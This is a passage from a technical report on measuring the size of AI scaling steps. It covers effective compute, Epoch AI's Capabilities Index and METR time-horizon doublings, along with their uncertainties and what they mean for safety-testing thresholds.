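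The same relation converts a step in capability score into a step in effective compute. If the method stays fixed, multiplying compute by K raises the score by k × ln K. Turning this around for a step of size ΔC gives

K = exp(ΔC / k).

The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which probably involved a decrease in raw training compute, measured 0.56 units. With a slope of k = 0.168, that is equivalent to exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times as much effective compute. The estimate is about 16 times at k = 0.20 and about 106 times at k = 0.12. It varies this much because k is in the exponent, where modest differences in the slope have a large effect.

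The value of k can decide whether a rule applies. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 2.28 at its high setting and its successor o3 scored 2.51, a step of 0.23 units. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute would not apply to o3 at the mean k, which gives a factor of 3.9, or at k = 0.20, which gives 3.2. It would apply at k = 0.12, which gives 6.8.

When Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to every model with an estimate of its training compute, they got k = 0.22, which would make the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 only about 13-fold. They expect this fit to overestimate k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fitted value includes some of the gains from better methods.

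A more basic problem with applying these numbers to GPT-5 is that all the estimates of k from the LLaMA families describe the effect of scaling up pretraining, while GPT-5 is a reasoning model that owes much of its performance to reinforcement learning. The factor of 28 is an estimate of how much more pretraining GPT-4.5 would have needed to reach GPT-5's score if scores had kept rising with compute as they did in the LLaMA families. Nobody has tested that estimate. Perhaps no amount of additional pretraining would produce the same gains on hard mathematics problems, in which case the step has no finite size in effective compute on those problems.

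The relation also assumes that better methods raise b and don't change k. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, such methods give parallel lines, and the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. Methods that change k give lines that spread apart, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happened with the Transformer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that methods may change k but didn't have enough data to test this.

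### Including reinforcement learning

A measure of effective compute for current models needs a baseline curve that covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to providing one. It fits a joint scaling law that predicts a model's reward after reinforcement learning from its size, its pretraining data and the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The researchers used this law to compare 400 ways of dividing the compute between the two stages for each model size and total budget, instead of training all the models.

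One study found that lower pretraining loss predicts a higher reward for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that more pretraining data makes the reward rise faster as reinforcement learning continues. The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. A developer could use a scaling law like this to plot performance against total training compute, with the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning at each point, and read a new model's effective compute from the curve. This would be a better measure than loss, which mainly describes the pretrained model.

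The result would still depend on how the developer scored performance. The researchers distinguish pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, from pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts (this k is unrelated to the slope above). Reinforcement learning contributes more directly to pass@1, while pass@k is more sensitive to the scale of pretraining. A step that consisted mainly of reinforcement learning would therefore probably look larger on pass@1 than on pass@k. It isn't obvious which measure matters more for safety. Reliable success in one attempt matters if the model acts on its own, but someone misusing a model may be able to try a hundred times and keep the one answer that works.

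Forethought wrote that no work yet provides a clean function from compute to compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning, and explained why one is hard to get. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, so it may hardly work on models too small to succeed. Small experiments are therefore a poor guide to larger ones. Much of its value probably comes from improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, and there is no standard way to measure that improvement. It also comes at the end of training, so an experiment has to account for every earlier choice of data and pretraining. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

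If that is right, measuring the gain from reinforcement learning on a small model would understate the gain for a large one. For a developer deciding whether it needs to test again, understating the gain would be more dangerous than overstating it.

### The case for a rough common unit

The strongest argument for effective compute is that it covers both ways developers can advance, by adding chips and by improving methods. A measure that covers only one is easy to misread. Even a rough conversion between the two gives them a common unit, which allows comparisons that would otherwise be impossible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months. This was considerably faster than hardware improved over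 the same period, but growth in compute still contributed more to overall performance.

However, the 90 percent interval around the 8-month estimate runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold gain per year to a gain of less than 50 percent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. It adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data or from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. Effective compute doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it includes all the progress that raw compute doesn't explain, and that progress may behave very differently in the next scaling step.

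How much this matters depends on the use. A developer deciding when to run its own safety tests can use a rough number, because it can err on the side of caution. For o3, it could take the lowest plausible k, get a factor of 6.8 and test the model. If that estimate were too high, the developer would have run an unnecessary round of tests. The developer also has better data than outsiders, since it can train a series of models with its own baseline and measure the slope directly. It can also calculate effective compute from loss during a training run, long before it could assemble scores on dozens of benchmarks.

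Converting to effective compute is less useful for an outsider who starts from a capability score. Suppose one step is 0.2 units and another is 0.4. The second is larger whatever the value of k, and exactly twice as large on a logarithmic scale. Converting both steps adds the uncertainty in k but no new information about the models. The conversion is useful mainly when a rule or forecast is written in terms of compute.

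Effective compute is least suitable as a limit that several companies agree to observe. Each company would choose its own baseline and test data, and would have a reason to choose ones that made its steps look small. Companies could avoid this by agreeing on shared test data and a public baseline, such as an open training recipe with published results at many sizes. They would also have to agree on when to replace the baseline, since an outdated one can make a fourfold step look sevenfold, as in the LSTM comparison.

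## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues used to estimate effective compute can also measure a scaling step without converting it into compute. The scale is a capability index, which gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. An index works even for models whose developers disclose nothing about training. The measured size of a step depends on which benchmarks go into the index and on the formula that combines them.

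### The trouble with averages

The simplest index averages a model's percentage scores. Its main fault is saturation, which means that once models come close to the top score on a benchmark, further progress barely changes their scores. Suppose an index averages six benchmarks, and a model scores 98 percent on five of them and 10 percent on the sixth. If its successor reaches 60 percent on the sixth, the average rises by only about 8 points, because the other five scores can barely rise.

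When an index's benchmarks saturate, its publisher can replace them with harder ones, but the same models then score lower. The company Artificial Analysis occasionally revises the set of benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one. Comparing an older model's score from the earlier version with Astra's score from the later one would understate the step by 8 points.

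Running every old model on the new tests would make the scores comparable but not always informative. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids these problems by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. Epoch AI uses the formula from Ho and colleagues' paper:

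score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. The slope is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, since models solve them a few at a time as they improve.

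For GPT-4.5 (2.09 on the paper's scale) and GPT-5 (2.65), on an imaginary benchmark with slope 4 and difficulty 2.4, the formula predicts

GPT-4.5: σ(4 × (2.09 − 2.4)) = σ(−1.24) = 22 percent

GPT-5: σ(4 × (2.65 − 2.4)) = σ(1.00) = 73 percent.

On a much easier benchmark, with the same slope and a difficulty of 1, the same step moves the score only from 98.7 to 99.9 percent. On a harder one, with a difficulty of 4, it moves the score from 0.05 to about 0.5 percent. The step in capability is 0.56 units in all three cases, but only the benchmark of middle difficulty shows it clearly.

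In practice, researchers work backwards from scores to capabilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate one number for each of 179 models and two for each of 38 benchmarks. A program adjusts these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, because nobody runs every model on every test. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

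Some of Epoch AI's data from 2025 show how the index connects models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice problems for a high-school mathematics competition. The FrontierMath column covers the first three of that benchmark's four tiers. A dash means the data contain no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
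|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 11% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K distinguishes between weaker models, the competition problems distinguish between mid-level ones, and FrontierMath can still measure models stronger than GPT-5. GPT-4's scores on GSM8K and the competition problems help show how difficult the two benchmarks are relative to each other.

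This connection can be weak. Only five models in these data have scores on both GSM8K and the competition problems, and all five score above 80 percent on the first and below 10 percent on the second. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so such scores give only a rough estimate of a model's capability. For a given slope, a rise from 1 to 4 percent corresponds to the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to about 80 percent. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty also link these two, and the distance between early and recent models depends heavily on them. Ho and colleagues expect their fit to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, since few models have done well on them yet.

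### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

The formula closely resembles those used in item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In a common version, σ gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, and each question has its own difficulty and slope. The ECI applies the same curve to the average score on a whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues chose this because they wanted to include as many benchmarks as possible, and many have no public results for individual questions.

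Fitting a sigmoid to a benchmark's average score can misjudge models, because an average of many sigmoids is generally not a sigmoid. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 1 and the other half a difficulty of 4, all with slope 4. A model with a capability of 2 answers nearly all the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones, and scores 49 percent. A model with a capability of 3 scores 51 percent. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, the best models would take almost two years to make that two-point gain. No single sigmoid has a plateau in the middle, so the fit would misjudge models in that range. This is an extreme case, but results for single questions would reveal a problem that the average hides.

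The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100 percent. Guessing earns about 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the shortcut matters. To track the price of AI services, Zhu built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Its ranking of models correlates with the ECI's at 0.93. Zhu also fitted a proper item response model to each of five benchmarks with readable records for individual questions, and compared each model's ranking with the overall one. The median correlation was 0.73, but on a set of chess puzzles it was only 0.10, apparently because skill at chess puzzles has little to do with what the other benchmarks have in common.

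### What one point means

The scores don't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is about 13 points.

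An ECI value means little by itself, but the difference between two values is easier to interpret. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) interpret only differences when they use the ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. They compared four pairs of models one major generation apart, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, and found an average difference of about 12 points. The differences ranged from 9.9 to 16.3, so a generation is only a rough unit. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

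The frontier (the highest ECI among available models) rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Gringras and Salahshoor. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists that model at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. At 14 points a year, a typical generational gain of 12 points takes about ten months.

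These comparisons assume that a point is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Changing the unit or zero point doesn't affect this claim, because the ratio between two steps stays the same, but a nonlinear rescaling can change that ratio.

Ho and colleagues also ran their fit on a longer data series, which puts GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The sizes of the two steps between these models depend on the scale:

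| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| 24 × C | 14.6 | 23.8 | 1.6 |
| e<sup>C</sup> | 2.31 | 8.55 | 3.7 |
| 1 − e<sup>−C</sup> | 0.166 | 0.124 | 0.75 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order. They also fit the benchmark scores equally well, because taking the logarithm of e<sup>C</sup> gives C, and the sigmoid then applies as before. No benchmark result can therefore show that C is the right scale and e<sup>C</sup> the wrong one. Ho and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is simple and because scores tend to follow roughly that shape as compute grows. Whether two steps on the ECI count as equal depends on that choice.

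This may help explain why many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though the later step is 1.6 times as large on the index. Ho and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could arise because people had seen many intermediate models before GPT-5, and because there is little data on early models. People's impressions may also follow something closer to the last scale in the table, on which the earlier step was larger.

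Ho and colleagues tried one other curve, in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 percent and is flat on either side. It fits the data about as well as the sigmoid, explaining 87 percent of the variation in scores compared with 86 percent. But the choice of curve can change which step is larger. For the models in the earlier example that scored 50, 75 and 95 percent, the first step is larger on the straight line and the second is larger on the sigmoid. The choice matters less for models that score between about 20 and 80 percent on several benchmarks, because the sigmoid is nearly straight in that range.

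The best argument for C is that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line over time and with the logarithm of training compute, even though the fit used neither. This makes C a good scale for forecasting, but it doesn't establish that equal steps in C are equally hard to achieve or bring equal risks.

### How much one number leaves out

A formula with one number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, which it would not do if capability were many unrelated skills. Its predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points, based on the mean squared error that Ho and colleagues report. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81 percent of the variation between models.

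The index's errors in predicting benchmark scores follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who used principal components analysis and found that two combinations of scores accounted for most of the differences between models. The first was close to general capability, as the index measures it. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

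In Epoch AI's data, for example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 133.6, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 134.7. But on the competition problems, Claude scored 9 percent and GPT-4.1 mini scored 45 percent.

A general index can hide changes that matter for safety testing, because a model's abilities don't all change by the same amount or in the same direction. A new model that gains in coding and loses in vision may show no step at all on the index, and a large gain in one dangerous ability may hardly register. Only one of the paper's 38 benchmarks, Cybench, is a dedicated test of hacking, so a model that improved only at hacking would change just one of the 38 scores.

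Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index (ECI). A model with an ECI of 155 may have a mathematics score of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with an ECI of 160. The cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general one leaves out. These indices are more useful to a developer worried about one particular danger, but they draw on fewer scores. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field to calculate one.

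A single capability number works even less well for comparing models with people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can put people above models on one test and below them on the other, so the paper uses four numbers instead.

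Checks against outside evidence are easier to pass than they seem. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and about 0.70 with ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Zhu says almost any competent measure would pass these tests. Models have improved so much that even a rough scale will rank most of them correctly.

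Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their analysis with two other indices, LMArena's ratings and the Artificial Analysis index. Their main findings, that papers test models well behind the frontier and that the gap is growing, had the same direction on both. A third finding, about the smaller differences between the model a paper tested and a stronger one from the same family, held on LMArena's ratings but not on the Artificial Analysis index. The indices can therefore disagree about small differences even when they agree about large ones, which is a problem for a developer that intends to take small steps. Gringras and Salahshoor call the ECI the "least-bad option" for summarizing capability in one number.

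### The error in a single step

The estimated long-run pace of progress depends little on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full list, and 95 percent of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

Single steps are less stable. In the paper, the step from o3 to GPT-5 is a quarter as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (0.14 against 0.56 units). In Epoch AI's 2025 data, with all the reasoning models on their high settings, it is about two fifths as large (5.4 against 13.1 points). The models are the same, but the two fits used different collections of scores. In the Epoch data, GPT-5 also rates slightly lower on its high reasoning setting (149.6) than on medium (150.0), although the high setting scored better on both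 mathematics benchmarks, so differences of a point or less are evidently noise.

The estimate also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 and its score on another implies 2.6. If the two benchmarks have the same slope and both scores are near the middle of the range, the fit puts the model at about 2.3. If the publisher of the second benchmark splits it into two similar halves, each half counts as separate evidence and the estimate rises to about 2.4. That increase is equivalent to two months of progress, even though the model's answers are the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which they could remove by using individual questions instead of benchmark scores.

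The error also depends on how often people have tested a model. On Zhu's scale the median standard error is 0.135, but individual models range from 0.033 to 3.337. The strongest models have the smallest errors, with a median of 0.084 in the top fifth against 0.187 in the bottom fifth, because companies and testers run them on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected them to have the largest errors, because they saturate so many benchmarks.

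This helps anyone measuring steps at the frontier, but a step includes the errors of both models. If each model's estimate has an independent standard error of 0.084, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.084, or about 0.12. A new model will probably have a larger error at first, before outsiders have had time to test it. Epoch AI doesn't give a model an ECI value until it has scores on at least four benchmarks.

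Zhu refitted the scale after removing six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models, because they showed signs of contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But Zhu's estimate of how steeply prices rise with capability, which depends on the distances between models, fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48 (measured as the change in the logarithm of price per standard deviation of capability). When Zhu allowed for error in the capability scores more conservatively, the estimate fell by only a quarter.

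This is indirect evidence about scaling steps, because the gain in average capability among the models on sale barely changed. But it does show that near-perfect agreement on rankings doesn't guarantee agreement on the distances between models, including the size of a scaling step.

Epoch AI also refits the index as new models and benchmarks arrive, so values may shift slightly even for models with no new scores. Epoch AI's 2026 overview lists 41 benchmarks, and the organization may also revise the two anchor models. A research index should work this way, because more data improve the estimates. But if a rule set a limit using the index, a step that was just under the limit in March could be just over it in June. A developer and a regulator would have to agree on one frozen version of the index before the step, and replace it when its benchmarks saturate.

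### Testing for an acceleration

A long series of index values can show whether progress is speeding up. This matters for rules as well as forecasts, because one of Anthropic's thresholds refers to a doubling of the pace. Ho and colleagues test for acceleration by plotting the capability of frontier models over time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the method also estimates. If the second line is at least twice as steep as the first, they count this as an acceleration.

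They first tried the test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. In one example set-up, 600 models appear over ten years, and each gets scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. When the pace of progress doubled across all models and the scores had a realistic amount of noise, the test detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

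The test also reported accelerations in artificial data that had none, 38 percent of the time on average and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the series. If someone initially puts the chance of an acceleration at 20 percent, and the test never misses a real one, a positive result raises that chance to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation.

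On the real data, the test puts the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the breakpoint moved to mid-2024.

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. The estimated break came a few months before the first of them, but the method is noisy enough that the date could easily be off by that much. Time horizons also show faster progress from 2024, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is spurious, although both results rely on many of the same models.

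The two-line method works best for sudden changes, and Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more continuous. Gradual changes also bring back the problem of the curved scale. If C rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, e<sup>C</sup> rises by 73 percent a year, so the yearly steps keep getting larger on that scale, while on the scale 1 − e<sup>−C</sup> they keep getting smaller. The same history can therefore look like an acceleration or a slowdown. But if the pace doubles overnight, it doubles on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor.

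## Time horizons and their doublings

METR's time horizon expresses capability in human working time, a more familiar unit than ECI points. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The size of a scaling step is the number of times the horizon doubles from the old model to the new one.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

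*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes about 3 seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between two formats, and 8 hours to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

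METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

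The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. A program chooses h and β to match the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The main difference from the ECI is that a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of AI models' scores.

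Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the slope of the logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons. A ratio of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that slope, a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of the time on 5-hour tasks.

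The curve is this shallow because the time a task takes people only roughly predicts whether a model can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model reaches 80 percent success only when the tasks are short enough that they include few it can't do.

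The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests another possible reason. If a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The 80 percent horizon would then be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, which would explain much, but not all, of the gap.

### Counting the doublings

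The size of a step, measured in doublings, is log<sub>2</sub>(new horizon / old horizon). In January, METR (2026) published a table of horizons for an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, alongside its estimates from the original suite.

| Step | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 56 to 138 minutes: 1.3 doublings | 60 to 214 minutes: 1.8 doublings |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 to 289 minutes: 1.1 doublings | 214 to 320 minutes: 0.6 doublings |

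Doublings can be added, so the total increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite is 2.4 doublings. METR estimates that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 is about eight months of progress, and the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is about two and a half months.

These two steps were nearly equal on the original tasks, but on the enlarged suite the first is three times as large as the second. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. It considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so changing them also slightly altered what the horizon measures.

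A step can also have a different size at 80 percent than at 50 percent. The formula for the 80 percent horizon implies

doublings at 80% = doublings at 50% + 2/β<sub>old</sub> − 2/β<sub>new</sub>.

If β falls from 0.86 to 0.7, a step that adds 1.8 doublings to the 50 percent horizon adds only about 1.3 to the 80 percent horizon. The new model would be much better at long tasks but would have gained less in reliability. Over the long run, the two horizons grew at almost the same pace in Kwa and colleagues' data, doubling every 207 days at 50 percent and every 204 days at 80 percent.

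### The error in a difference

METR's 95 percent intervals are wide. On the enlarged suite, they run from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 117 to 480 for GPT-5, and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their length. The estimated step between these two models is 0.6 doublings, and the margin would be about 1.5 either way if their errors were independent, so Opus 4.5 might have the shorter horizon.

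But the errors aren't independent, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the suite includes unusually easy 3-hour tasks, both horizons come out too long, and much of the error cancels in the ratio. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors as highly correlated between models. With an illustrative correlation of 0.7, the margin would shrink from 1.5 doublings to about 0.8. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 would then be clearly positive, but the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would still be compatible with zero.

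The published intervals can't provide the margin of error for a step between two models, because METR calculates each model's interval separately, by repeatedly drawing a random selection of tasks and refitting the curve. To find the error in the step, METR would have to use the same random selection for both models and record the ratio of their horizons each time. METR publishes the data, so an outsider could also do this.

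Testing both models on the same tasks doesn't help when the new one is unusually good at one kind of task. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated horizons using only its private tasks. Most 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, or by 0.7 doublings. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR thinks this success was probably genuine, so a few tasks can change the size of a step by more than the measured step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5.

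In a January note on the method's limits by one of its main authors, METR (2026) says that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than estimates of a single model's horizon, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. Those leads are 0.14 and 0.26 doublings, so the method can't reliably distinguish the small steps a cautious developer would want to take.

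### Does a doubling have a natural meaning?

The best argument for the unit is that people can interpret it without knowing anything about benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this link to an outside scale as the key idea of the method. The ECI does without this link, so it can include the many benchmarks that have no human times.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI runs, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can delegate every task under an hour, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over. The remaining failures tend to be more complicated, so each one may need more human labor to fix.

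A horizon's meaning also depends on whose time METR counts. In one test, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer, and it would be roughly 2 to 4 doublings shorter if METR used the maintainers' times.

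This affects the horizon itself more than the size of a step. If every task took maintainers a tenth as long, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the ratio between two models would stay the same. A bias changes the size of a step only if it varies with task length or between models. Critics of the time horizon have raised several biases that could vary this way.

### Uncertain human times

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. In its March analysis, it found that 80 percent of such estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, an error of up to two doublings.

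Even random errors in estimated task length bias the results near the top of the suite. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction would shorten the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR has little confidence in the figure. Leaving out people who failed creates the opposite bias. If many people failed the hardest tasks, the times of those who succeeded understate how long the tasks take.

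METR replies that its main result is the long-run trend, which hardly changes when it adds random errors to the task lengths, because the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. This is a good defense of the trend but a weak one for a single step between two recent models, because both models' horizons depend heavily on the long tasks, most of which METR hasn't timed. The January note concedes that a systematic error in those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

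Kwa and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in their results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They think the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench tasks take may have guessed too low on the easiest ones, which made weaker models look worse and progress look faster. Steps measured on SWE-bench Verified would be about twice as large as steps measured on their own tasks.

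### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. No task in the original suite involves working with other people or AI systems. Software can score the tasks automatically, which makes them similar to the tasks that companies use in reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on them than on other work.

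To test this, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without changing the steps much. The test had a limited range, though, since software could score even the tasks in the messier half.

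Ramez Naam's evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is harder to reconcile with equal steps. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the new models are smaller steps in real work than in METR's tests. But his evidence covers only four months at one company, and usage data can mislead because staff may give harder work to better models.

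METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work that depends more on judgment. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though progress on some abilities still followed an exponential trend. A step of one doubling on tasks that software can check may therefore come with a much smaller gain on work that depends on judgment.

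### A doubling at minutes and at weeks

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings.

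Part of the reason may be that people spend a roughly fixed amount of time getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three quarters of the time. So a 10-minute task may contain little more real work than a 5-minute one.

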